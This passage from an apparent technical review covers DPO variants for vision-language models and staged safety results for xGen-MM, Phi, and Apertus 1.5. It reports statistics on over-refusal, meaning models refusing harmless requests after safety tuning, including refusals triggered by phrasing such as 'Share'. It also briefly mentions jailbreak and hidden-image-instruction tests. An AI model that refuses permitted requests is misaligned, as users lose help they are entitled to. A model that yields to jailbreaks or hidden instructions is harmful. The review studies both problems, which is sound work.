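$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} = -\log \sigma\big(M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}\big)$$

The model could lower this term by getting worse without the description. To prevent that, C²-DPO also applies the ordinary DPO loss to the same pair with the description removed. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, using either addition without the other gave no improvement on Object HalBench.

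Most of the benefit came from the descriptions. LLaVA hallucinated in 27.4% of its Object HalBench answers after DPO without descriptions, 5.9% after DPO with them and 4.8% after C²-DPO. Peng and colleagues reported 4.3% for SENTINEL on the same test, so the further improvement from C²-DPO is no larger than the variation between teams.

The new loss helped more when the descriptions were incomplete. When Ko and colleagues masked them during training with a probability of 50%, Qwen2-VL-2B's rate was 13.0% with ordinary DPO and 8.4% with C²-DPO. Because the missing context is text, these experiments provide little evidence about whether DPO teaches a model to use the image.

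### When the good answer becomes less likely

In the earlier example of the kitchen photograph, where the rejected answer adds an imaginary chair and β is 0.1, training can produce the same DPO loss in two very different ways:

| | Before training | Chosen answer rises | Both answers fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −20 | −18 | −23 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −18 | −23 | −28 |
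| Margin | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| mDPO's anchor term | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.854 |
| Imitation loss on the chosen answer | 20 | 18 | 23 |

In the last column, the accurate description is about 20 times less likely than before training (*e*³ is 20.1). Both answers have lost probability, which has gone to other answers. Those answers may be better, or they may wrongly mention a dog under the table, and training on this pair doesn't teach the model which of them to prefer.

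This likelihood displacement happens partly because the two answers in a pair are usually similar. Phrases such as "near the window" often appear in both, even after the point where the answers first differ. Training that makes such a phrase less likely in the rejected answer tends to make it less likely in the chosen one too.

Developers need to log the two implicit rewards separately because the problem isn't visible in the margin alone. Huang and colleagues logged both for InternVL3-14B. With plain DPO, the average reward of the chosen answers rose at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25. This case is milder than the example above because the chosen answers were still more likely than before training.

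Their method, ACPO, reduces the pressure on the rejected answer once the margin is large enough. It multiplies that answer's reward by a factor α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \alpha\, \hat r_l\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat r_w - 0.1\,(N_w + N_l)}{\hat r_l}$$

*N_w* and *N_l* are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, so longer answers have a higher target margin. The software keeps α between 0.3 and 0.95. Suppose the two answers total 100 tokens, which sets the target at 10, and the chosen answer's reward is 5. If the rejected answer's reward is −4, the margin is still below the target. The formula gives 1.25, which the software cuts to 0.95, so training pushes the rejected answer down almost as hard as DPO does. If the rejected answer's reward is −20, α falls to its minimum of 0.3. The scaling also reduces the margin used in training, so training continues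 to raise the chosen answer for longer.

With ACPO, the reward ended near +10 for chosen answers and near −20 for rejected ones. Huang and colleagues compared ACPO with five other methods on the same 320,000 pairs. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss, SimPO drops the reference model, β-DPO adjusts β for each batch, and DPO-Shift makes a fixed adjustment, whereas ACPO recalculates its adjustment.

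| Training | POPE, InternVL3-14B | POPE, InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

ACPO was the only method that improved both models. Its lead over DPO-Shift on the larger model is far too small to matter on a test with so many wrong labels, but on the smaller model it leads by about 2.5 points. The preference data is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

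It is less clear that displacement caused plain DPO's lower POPE scores, since the displacement was so mild and ACPO changes the strength of training as well as its balance. The paper's test of ACPO without the factor α doesn't settle this, because setting α to 1 gives plain DPO.

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a more direct remedy in mixed preference optimisation, the method behind InternVL3.5. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

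$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The imitation term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. It rises when that answer becomes less probable, even if its margin over the rejected answer is growing, as in the kitchen example. The quality term scores each answer separately, much as mDPO's anchor scores the chosen one.

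An imitation loss is easy to add, but it needs chosen answers worth imitating, and it doesn't make the model rely more on the image. InternVL2.5-26B gave more false "yes" answers on POPE after mixed preference optimisation than before. Huang and colleagues left mixed preference optimisation out of their comparison, so it is unclear whether ACPO's extra complexity achieves more than an imitation loss would.

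### When easy pairs dominate

Some preference pairs are easy because the rejected answer is obviously wrong, while others are hard because the two answers may differ only in a small detail. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) held back a tenth of their pairs, ranked them by difficulty and tracked their rewards as LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on the rest. The rewards rose faster on the easy pairs, and those on the hard pairs stayed lower throughout training.

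DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, which should limit this. But crude differences recur across many pairs, so the model probably learns them first.

DA-DPO uses two existing models to estimate how difficult each preference pair is. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, rates how well each answer fits the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B supplies the probability of each answer. A pair is easy if the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one on these measures. Each pair then gets its own β, from 0.2 for the hardest to 0.4 for the easiest, and a higher β makes a pair's influence fade sooner. For example, if training has widened the difference in log-probability between the two answers by 20 in both a hard pair with a β of 0.22 and an easy pair with a β of 0.38, the hard pair has about 14 times as much influence.

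On GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.0 before preference training, 45.3 after DPO and 59.8 after DA-DPO. This is the most striking result but also the least controlled, because another team had released the DPO model and its training may have differed in other ways. In Qiu and colleagues' own runs, DPO lowered the GQA score of LLaVA-1.5-13B by 2.1 points and that of LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 4.6, while DA-DPO lowered them by 1.5 and 0.4.

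DA-DPO's advantage over DPO is more consistent on hallucination. The share of the 13B model's AMBER descriptions that contained an invented object was 33.9% before tuning, 45.7% after DPO and 32.2% after DA-DPO, so DA-DPO's advantage came mostly from avoiding the increase that followed DPO. DA-DPO also raised coverage from 52.4% to 59.0%. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 70.4% to 59.0% with DPO and to 51.8% with DA-DPO, but coverage fell too.

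Deleting easy pairs works less well than reweighting them. Removing the easiest half raised the 7B model's GQA score from 45.3 to 56.3, but lowered its score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, from 57.7 to 52.2. DA-DPO, which reweights the pairs instead, scored 64.8 on SEED-Bench.

It is also unclear whether models learn more from hard pairs. Qiu and colleagues trained on one quarter of the data at a time. When CLIP ranked the pairs by difficulty, training on the hardest quarter gave a hallucination rate of 41.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 52.7% for the easiest. When LLaVA ranked them, the two rates were almost identical (46.7% and 46.3%). Some pairs may be ranked as hard only because their labels are wrong.

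### Overfitting in safety training

Safety pairs often contrast a short, cautious refusal with a long, harmful answer. The model may learn to recognise one of these styles instead of what makes a request dangerous. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in text-only models in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They estimated how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the words in each answer, a quantity called mutual information. They then split 20,000 pairs in half by how much this value differed between the two answers.

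DPO on the unbalanced half produced larger margins but slightly less safe models. Mistral-7B gave 1.3 percentage points more safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, when trained on the balanced half, and 4 points more on XSTest's unsafe questions.

Their method, B-DPO, reduces the weight of the answer with the higher mutual information and increases the other's. If the chosen answer's value is twice the rejected one's, the two weights are about 0.52 and 1.48. A scaling factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in DPO. Using the same pairs, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of StrongReject requests that each model handled safely:

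| Model | Untuned | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |

Mistral's results also illustrate overfitting. DPO made the model much safer on these plain requests, but lowered its share of safe answers from 77.0% to 65.3% under GCG, an attack that adds a machine-generated string to a request. With B-DPO, the share under GCG was 81.8%.

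Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show whether B-DPO causes more needless refusals. B-DPO may also work against ACPO, because the safe answer to a harmful request usually had the higher mutual information. This makes B-DPO push harder against the unsafe answer, whereas ACPO reduces that pressure. Anyone adapting B-DPO to images should closely monitor the reward of the chosen answers.

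### Giving some words more weight

DPO compares whole answers, although a hallucination may be a single word. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, use the model's uncertainty to decide which words need more training. Their method, UE-DPO, compares the model's predictions for a clear image and a noisy copy. A word in the chosen answer gets extra weight if its score hardly depends on the image and the model favours the word it predicts from the noisy copy. In the rejected answer, UE-DPO reduces the penalty on words that depend on the image, since many of them are correct.

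They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with two sets of preference data, using DPO and UE-DPO on each:

| Preference data | MMHal-Bench, DPO | MMHal-Bench, UE-DPO | AMBER descriptions with an invented object, DPO | AMBER descriptions with an invented object, UE-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs | 60% | 48% | 22.9% | 17.4% |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 pairs | 38% | 37% | 13.4% | 12.5% |

Plain DPO on the RLAIF-V pairs did better than UE-DPO on the RLHF-V pairs. The RLAIF-V set is both larger and different in kind, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. But a developer with weak preference data would probably gain more from improving the data than from changing the loss.

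UE-DPO was more useful with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the RLHF-V pairs, plain DPO cut the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 44.4% to 22.6%, but raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 49% to 52%. UE-DPO lowered both, to 14.7% and 41%.

### Comparing the repairs with one another

Most of these papers compare their own repair with plain DPO on the same data, which is enough to show that the repair does something. It doesn't show which repair to choose. Huang and colleagues compared six losses, but none of the others was designed for images. Zou and colleagues come closer, with DPO, mDPO, OPPO and CHiP, another method that contrasts images. The table averages the hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench and AMBER:

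| Model | Untuned | DPO | mDPO | CHiP | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.2% | 42.1% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.3% | 23.7% | 24.0% | 23.4% | 22.3% |

On LLaVA-NeXT, all three methods that contrast images clearly beat plain DPO. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, no method lowered the rate by more than 2 points, and mDPO did no better than DPO. Zou and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, but many of their DPO and mDPO figures for it match those in the mDPO paper, so the DPO and mDPO models may not have been trained on the same pairs as the OPPO model. All four methods reduced accuracy on KIE-HVQA, which tests the ability to read text, by 12 to 16 points from 43.5%.

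In both comparisons, the team that ran the tests found its own method best, so a developer should find out which fault a model has before adopting any of these repairs. This mostly means logging the chosen and rejected rewards separately, recalculating them with the wrong image, and setting aside some pairs at each difficulty level.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards barely change when the image is wrong or missing | Wording alone separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones | An image-contrast term, as in mDPO or OPPO |
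| The margin is the same with and without a supplied description | The loss compares answers only under one version of the input | C²-DPO, especially if the descriptions are incomplete |
| The chosen answers' reward falls while the margin grows | The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards | An imitation loss or an anchor first, then ACPO |
| Rewards rise on easy held-out pairs and stall on hard ones | Crude differences dominate the early training | DA-DPO's reweighting, after checking the hard pairs for wrong labels |
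| Safety improves on plain requests but worsens under attack | The model has learned the style of the answers instead of the danger | More varied pairs, or B-DPO, so far tested only on text |
| Descriptions improve overall but still contain wrong details | Every word in an answer gets the same weight | Corrections of the model's own answers, or UE-DPO |

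## What released models show: safety results stage by stage

Most of the experiments so far come from researchers who tuned an existing model to test a method. Developers who release their own models train them in several stages, so a safety score for the finished model doesn't show which stage made it safer. For xGen-MM, however, Xue and colleagues published scores in August 2024 from before DPO, after DPO and after a final round of safety SFT. DPO accounted for almost none of the safety improvement.

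### xGen-MM: two stages under one name

Xue and colleagues used DPO to make the model's answers more helpful and more faithful to the image, and SFT to make it decline harmful requests. Someone who read only the abstract would reasonably assume that DPO made the model safe, because the abstract introduces "a safety-tuned model with DPO" and Salesforce put "dpo" in the released model's name.

The DPO pairs came from VLFeedback, whose answers GPT-4V had scored for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. For each of the 80,000 instructions, the answer with the highest average score became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Xue and colleagues dropped instructions where even the best answer scored badly, then trained for one epoch on the remaining 62,600 pairs.

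They also added a second DPO step to each iteration. The model answered the same question about a noisy copy of the image, and training treated this answer as another rejected one. The noise obscures visual detail, so these answers should contain the hallucinations the model is most prone to. Because the model generated them itself, the rejected answers were partly on-policy, which seems to help against hallucination.

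The SFT stage was much smaller. It consisted of three epochs on VLGuard's 2,000 unsafe examples and 5,000 ordinary examples, which Xue and colleagues added to discourage needless refusals. These are all the results they published for the two stages:

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO and safety SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard attack success rate (lower is better) | 56.6% | 54.9% | 5.2% |
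| HallusionBench | 56.3 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| POPE | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| SEED-Bench, images | 71.8 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| MMBench | 76.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| MME | 63.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| MMStar | 46.7 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

The attack success rate fell by 51.4 percentage points. SFT accounts for 49.7 points, or about 97% of the fall, and DPO for the other 1.7. SFT used about a third as many training examples as DPO, even counting each SFT example three times for the three epochs.

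The 1.7-point difference may be due to chance. If the figure covers all 1,000 unsafe requests in VLGuard's test split, the model answered 17 fewer of them after DPO. Two equally safe models would have more than a 40% chance of differing by at least 17 answers, assuming their answers were independent.

DPO did little to reduce hallucination either, although that was closer to its purpose. The HallusionBench score rose by 0.8 points, and the SFT stage then reversed more than half of that gain. The POPE score didn't change. Both tests use yes-or-no questions, so an improvement in descriptions could have gone undetected. Silkie, which Li and colleagues trained on the same source of preferences, improved on descriptions, but only modestly on AMBER.

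The preference pairs probably explain why DPO had so little effect on harmful output. Ethics was only one of three scores in the average, and Xue and colleagues don't report how many of the instructions were harmful. If neither answer in a pair is a refusal, the pair can't teach the model to refuse. With SPA-VL's pairs, which Zhang and colleagues built for safety, DPO almost eliminated LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench. So the xGen-MM results are good evidence that DPO on general preference data does little for safety, but they don't show that it would fail with suitable data.

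### What is missing from the xGen-MM results

The most important missing experiment is a run of the safety SFT without DPO. The difference between one column and the next is the change after each stage, but it may not be that stage's full contribution, because DPO could have made the model easier or harder to tune afterwards. DPO contributed nothing if SFT alone would have brought the rate down to 5%, but a great deal if SFT alone would have stopped at 20%, even though DPO had a tiny effect on its own. The first possibility looks more likely, because Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and ordinary examples without DPO, and it then answered under 1% of the unsafe requests in the same test.

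Xue and colleagues also did not use a safety test from another source, although FigStep and MM-SafetyBench were both available by then. Some of the fall to 5.2% may therefore reflect familiarity with VLGuard's images and phrasing.

They didn't test for over-refusal either. The four control benchmarks consist of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions on ordinary subjects, so a model that had begun to refuse questions about how to kill a Python process could get the same scores on all four. This is a realistic worry, because VLGuard tuning made LLaVA refuse more harmless questions even with 5,000 ordinary examples mixed in.

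Outsiders could fill most of these gaps with modest resources. Salesforce released the complete final model as *xgen-mm-phi3-mini-instruct-dpo-r-v1.5* under the Apache 2.0 licence, in four files totalling about 17 gigabytes. Running XSTest and MM-SafetyBench on this model and on the instruction-tuned one would show the combined effect of DPO and SFT on needless refusals and on responses to unfamiliar requests. A team could also tune the instruction-tuned model directly on VLGuard to approximate the missing run without DPO. It would have to pick its own 5,000 ordinary examples, since Xue and colleagues chose theirs at random.

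The September 2025 revision leaves out both stages. In it, Xue and colleagues report hallucination scores for the new 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models but no test of harmful output, so the revision doesn't show whether the newer models are safer than the older one.

Comparing hallucination between the two versions is also risky, because the two papers almost certainly score HallusionBench differently. The 2025 model with 4 billion parameters scores 36.5 on this benchmark, far below the 2024 model's 56.3. But GPT-4V scores only 39.3 in the same table as the 2025 model, and the new model's POPE score is slightly higher than the old one's (87.9 against 87.0).

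### Safety data in Microsoft's Phi models

Microsoft used safety data in both SFT and DPO for Phi-3-Vision, released in 2024. The preference pairs therefore address safety, which avoids the main weakness of xGen-MM's DPO stage. But if both stages teach refusals, comparing the model before SFT and after DPO can't show whether DPO was necessary.

Safety pairs also don't guarantee less hallucination. In Xue and colleagues' own tests, Phi-3-Vision scored 83.5 on POPE, while xGen-MM scored 87.0 before any DPO. Both models use Phi-3-mini as their language model, but their encoders, connectors and image data differ, and any of these could explain the gap.

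Aneja and colleagues describe training Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (March 2026) with SFT throughout and no preference stage. They added safety examples in the third and last phase, alongside long documents and tasks with several images. The safety data included VLGuard, WildGuard, Think-in-Safety and Hateful Memes, as well as Microsoft-generated examples of what the model should refuse.

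VLGuard can have made up only about 0.1% of that phase, since it has about 3,000 training examples, including the harmless ones, and the phase had 3.2 million. The other safety sets raise safety data's total share, but Aneja and colleagues don't say by how much.

They report a "defect rate" of 1.4% for text requests and 4.5% for requests with images, both from automated tests of whether the model follows safety policies. A defect is presumably an answer that breaks a policy, but the safety section doesn't define the term. It also doesn't give the number of requests or the share that were harmful, and these could change the meaning of the result considerably. If half of the image requests were harmless and the model handled all of those correctly, its defect rate on the harmful half would be 9%.

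The 4.5% therefore isn't comparable with xGen-MM's 5.2% on VLGuard. It also doesn't measure the effect of the safety examples, because Aneja and colleagues give no rate for the model before the third phase. The language model they started from had already been through Microsoft's safety process, so some of the refusals may result from that.

The more informative result is that the defect rate is about three times as high with images as with text. This fits the evidence that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when part of the request is an image. The comparison would be stronger evidence if Microsoft had given the model the same requests in both forms, as in the MMAligner experiments.

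### What DPO changed in Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, allows a much closer look at DPO in a current model. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give scores for both model sizes after each main training stage and confirm that the DPO stage used only text.

Few of the training examples before that stage were about safety. The SFT data had about 16,000 refusals among 3.7 million text conversations, or 0.4%. Reinforcement learning then used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and riddles.

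For DPO, Xu and colleagues took about 243,000 prompts from a public collection that covers reasoning, code, mathematics, conversation and safety. They discarded the original answers and trained the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO, which creates the preference pairs during training:

1. The model writes 12 answers to a prompt.
2. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, scores each answer for helpfulness.
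3. The best answer becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one.
4. Training updates the model on a batch of these pairs, and the updated model answers the next batch of prompts.

The 70-billion-parameter model gave short, brittle answers when trained this way from the start, so Xu and colleagues first put it through a round of ordinary DPO on about 246,000 fixed pairs of answers from 24 other models. The judge for those pairs scored truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Neither judge scored harmlessness separately.

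The table shows the results most relevant to safety, in percent. OR-Bench's hard subset consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful statements, and BBQ tests for social bias. Higher scores are better on both. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The charter score measures how well answers follow Apertus's published values.

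| Model and stage | OR-Bench requests refused | ToxiGen | BBQ | Charter score | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 3.6 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 33.4 | 51.7 |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 73.3 | 67.4 | 34.3 | 50.7 |
| 8B after DPO | 79.0 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 56.8 | 53.4 |
| 8B after charter training | 81.5 | 81.7 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 53.4 |
| 70B after SFT | 2.9 | 77.7 | 65.7 | 41.7 | 54.6 |
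| 70B after reinforcement learning | 24.7 | 83.8 | 68.1 | 50.9 | 56.1 |
| 70B after DPO | 67.6 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 56.9 |

The biggest change is in refusals. DPO raised the 8B model's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 7.6% to 79.0%, although the judge scored only helpfulness. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these requests deserve a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the exact rate.

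How the judge scores helpfulness may be the cause. Xu and colleagues tested the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on RewardBench 2, a set of answers with known preferences. When scoring for helpfulness alone, it ranked the preferred answer first in 91.8% of the safety cases, so it evidently doesn't reward a model for simply doing whatever the user asks.

Choosing from 12 answers could amplify a small tendency to refuse. If a model refuses a prompt 7.6% of the time, at least one of 12 answers will be a refusal about 61% of the time. If the judge ranks that refusal highest, it becomes the chosen answer. The updated model then refuses similar prompts more often, so later batches contain more refusals to choose from. Xu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but counting the refusals among the chosen answers during training would be one way to check it.

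A higher score on a safety benchmark does not necessarily come from safety training. On ToxiGen, the 8B model gained 19.5 points during reinforcement learning, which had no safety tasks, and only 8.6 during DPO. Better instruction following might account for much of the gain during reinforcement learning. BBQ scores also rose unevenly during DPO, by 12.4 points for the larger model and 0.4 for the smaller one.

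The 70B model also shows why testing just before DPO is useful. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose by 64.7 points between SFT and the final model, but a third of that rise came during reinforcement learning.

WMDP scores rose slightly during DPO at both sizes. DPO made the models less willing to answer, but it didn't remove the dangerous knowledge.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often Apertus complied with harmful requests at each stage. The xGen-MM results have the opposite gap, since Xue and colleagues tracked harmful answers but not needless refusals. DPO probably also made Apertus refuse more harmful requests, given that its refusals increased so much overall. But a developer needs both rates from the same checkpoints to know whether the model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

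### Apertus after all its training

Xu and colleagues do report how often the released models complied with harmful requests. On HarmBench, a text-only test, the 8B Apertus model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests and 31.5% of those that used a human-written jailbreak. Its overall rate was 26.5%, compared with 35.2% for Apertus 1.0. The 70B model improved less, from 31.9% to 29.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model similar in size to the 8B model, complied with only 1.6%.

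The 8B model refuses about four in five of OR-Bench's harmless but risky-sounding requests, yet complies with almost a third of harmful requests made through a jailbreak. It seems to have learned to react to how dangerous requests usually sound, which works well for plainly worded harmful requests but much less well for disguised ones.

Results are worse with images than with plain text. On MM-SafetyBench, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 38.0% of requests, or 34.2% with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the 70B model to 28.5%. Part of the difference between 1.3% and 38.0% must come from the tests, since a missing disclaimer can count as a failure on MM-SafetyBench. But the difference would also fit with refusals learned from text carrying over poorly to images.

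In a separate manual test, Xu and colleagues hid instructions inside images, including white text on a white background. They did not see the models follow any of the hidden instructions.

Running MM-SafetyBench on the 8B model from just before and just after DPO would show how much text-only DPO improves safety on prompts with images. Both sets of weights are public, so this needs no new training. If the attack success rate barely fell while refusals of text requests rose tenfold, that would be strong evidence that safety preference pairs need to include images.

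Xu and colleagues compare the finished model with Apertus 1.0 on HalluLens, a text-only test of hallucination. The 8B model now declines to answer 87.1% of questions about invented things, up from 27.0%. But on short factual questions about real things, it gives a false answer 71.5% of the time, almost the same as before (71.9%), and its share of correct answers fell from 18.8% to 15.2%. These figures reflect all of the new training, so we can't tell from them what DPO contributed.

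### The same image tests on several families

Xu and colleagues also ran MM-SafetyBench and POPE on models from other developers. Using one team's results avoids many of the differences in prompts and scoring that make separate papers hard to compare.

| Model | Unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 18.0% | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.0% | 88.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 25.1% | 88.7 |
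| Apertus 1.5 70B | 28.5% | 86.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 38.0% | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.4% | 87.8 |
| EuroVLM-9B | 52.1% | 88.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | 57.9% | 85.5 |
| Emu3 8B | 66.1% | 81.9 |

Among these models, a better score on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, did not mean fewer unsafe answers. Gemma 4 gave the fewest unsafe answers but had the lowest POPE score. EuroVLM came within 0.1 points of the best POPE score but gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

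Molmo2-8B did better on MM-SafetyBench than both Apertus models, although its developers describe no training after SFT. Its language model is Qwen3, and its unsafe rate is close to that of Qwen3-VL, which uses a language model from the same line. Much of both models' caution may come from Qwen3's text training. This is only a guess from two models, but ranking tuning methods by comparing finished models is risky because the choice of language model could easily matter more than whether the developer used DPO.

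### Who uses preference training, and for what

| Model | Preference training | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Vision (2024) | DPO | Safety among its aims, as in SFT |
| xGen-MM (2024) | DPO | Helpfulness and faithfulness to the image, with safety left to later SFT |
| BLIP-3 (2025 revision) | None described | – |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | Mixed preference optimisation | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | None described; distillation and reinforcement learning instead | – |
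| Molmo2 (2026) | None described | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (2026) | None described; safety examples in SFT | – |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | DPO on text | General answer quality, with some safety prompts |

Phi-3-Vision is the clearest case of a developer using preference pairs for safety. A model with a dash in the last column may still have had safety training, since a developer can also teach refusals through SFT or reinforcement learning, or start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests.

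Preference training for reasoning is not good evidence that a model is safe. Lou and colleagues tuned three models to handle everyday dangers. Before any safety tuning, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, an older relative of InternVL3.5, did worst of the three, even though it had already been through mixed preference optimisation.

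## What the tuning costs in capability and needless refusals

Zong and colleagues titled their VLGuard paper *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. That description is fair for tests of ordinary ability, but much less so for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which tuned models may needlessly refuse. Tuning can also make answers less informative or make a model more confident when it is wrong, and safety papers seldom measure either effect.

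### Scores on control benchmarks

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on four sets of image questions before and after SFT with VLGuard. The largest loss was 1.2 points, on ScienceQA. The score on VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people, rose by 2 to 3 points. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant decline in general ability after DPO or PPO on SPA-VL, and xGen-MM's control scores barely changed.

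Control benchmark results don't rule out that tuning has made the model refuse more often, because these benchmarks rarely include prompts that resemble those it has learned to refuse.

DPO can reduce a model's capabilities. Plain DPO lowered two InternVL3 models' POPE scores by about 2 points, while ACPO, trained on the same preference pairs, avoided the loss, so the drop in that case came from the training method and not from the data alone.

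### Needless refusals in tuned models

Even with 5,000 ordinary examples mixed in, VLGuard tuning made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse 26 more of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, lowering the share it answered from 91.2% to 80.8%. This result is defensible because Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, answered only 74.0% of them. Image training had made the model much more willing to answer, and safety tuning reversed only part of that change. The tuned LLaVA also answered fewer of the test's unsafe questions than Vicuna did (6.0% against 9.5%).

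The defence is weaker on tests with images. Chen and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reprints results from Rong and colleagues for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Model and training | Source of the harmless requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SFT with VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard | 0.4% | 4.5% |
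| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SFT with VLGuard mixed in | SPA-VL | 14.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, PPO on SPA-VL | SPA-VL | 14.7% | about 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, SFT on VLGuard | MOSSBench | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, SFT on Think-in-Safety | MOSSBench | 21% | 64% |

Needless refusals look like a trivial problem on VLGuard's own harmless requests, but the same tuned model refuses more than two thirds of SPA-VL's harmless requests. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because SPA-VL's requests are meant to draw out harmful answers and even the harmless ones probably touch on sensitive subjects. However, the original LLaVA refused only 14.7% of them.

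The model trained with PPO on SPA-VL refused fewer requests, but it had the advantage of having trained on the same kind of request. Chen and colleagues show an example of the SPA-VL DPO model refusing a harmless question but don't report how often this happens. This is a serious gap, since that model is one of the main pieces of evidence that DPO on image pairs makes a model safe.

Chen and colleagues traced many of the refusals to the wording of the training data. In VLGuard's training set, "share" appears only in harmful requests, while more than 80% of the harmless ones begin with "what". When the researchers reworded VLGuard's harmless test requests to begin with "Share", the refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%. For the SPA-VL model, rewording harmless requests to begin with "What" raised the refusal rate from about 39% to 79%. Both models had learned partly from incidental phrasing,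 and the problem comes more from the data than from the choice between SFT and preference training.

One alternative is to train without example refusals. Chen and colleagues tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which keeps only the half of DPO that lowers the probability of unwanted output. The resulting model refused 16.6% of SPA-VL's harmless requests, close to the original rate, and lost about 1 point on the control benchmarks. But 46% of its responses to VLGuard's harmful requests were irrelevant. With another method, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful material, the figure was 94%. Irrelevant answers avoid giving harmful help, but they also omit useful warnings, such as the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, and counting refusals doesn't reveal this problem.

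### Whether a balanced mix keeps the cost small

The usual explanation is that needless refusals come from unbalanced data, so adding harmless requests can prevent them. Zong and colleagues' results support this, since adding 5,000 ordinary examples removed most of the needless refusals that VLGuard caused on its own. Text-only examples worked as well as ones with images, so the extra data is easy to obtain.

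Training can also improve safety without a measured rise in refusals. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) describes PPO training on LLaVA-1.5 and tests it on XSTest's harmless questions, each with a random photograph attached. The average refusal rate fell from 4.7% to 4.0%. Attaching photographs was sensible because even a blank image changed how readily models refused in most of the model settings tested in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*.

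The number of ordinary examples can't fully explain needless refusals. The LLaVA model refused 68.7% of SPA-VL's harmless requests even though VLGuard made up only about 0.3% of its training data. A model can answer every ordinary question about a photograph of a bus and still refuse anything that sounds risky, because training on ordinary examples never penalises those refusals.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* tests a better mix of harmful and harmless requests. To teach models to refuse harmful requests to point at people or objects, the researchers also built harmless requests that closely resembled them. For example, asking "Who is the researcher?" about a photograph of two strangers invites a stereotype, but the question has a proper answer if the text adds that the person on the left leads a research project. The original model wrote the answers to the harmless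 requests, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

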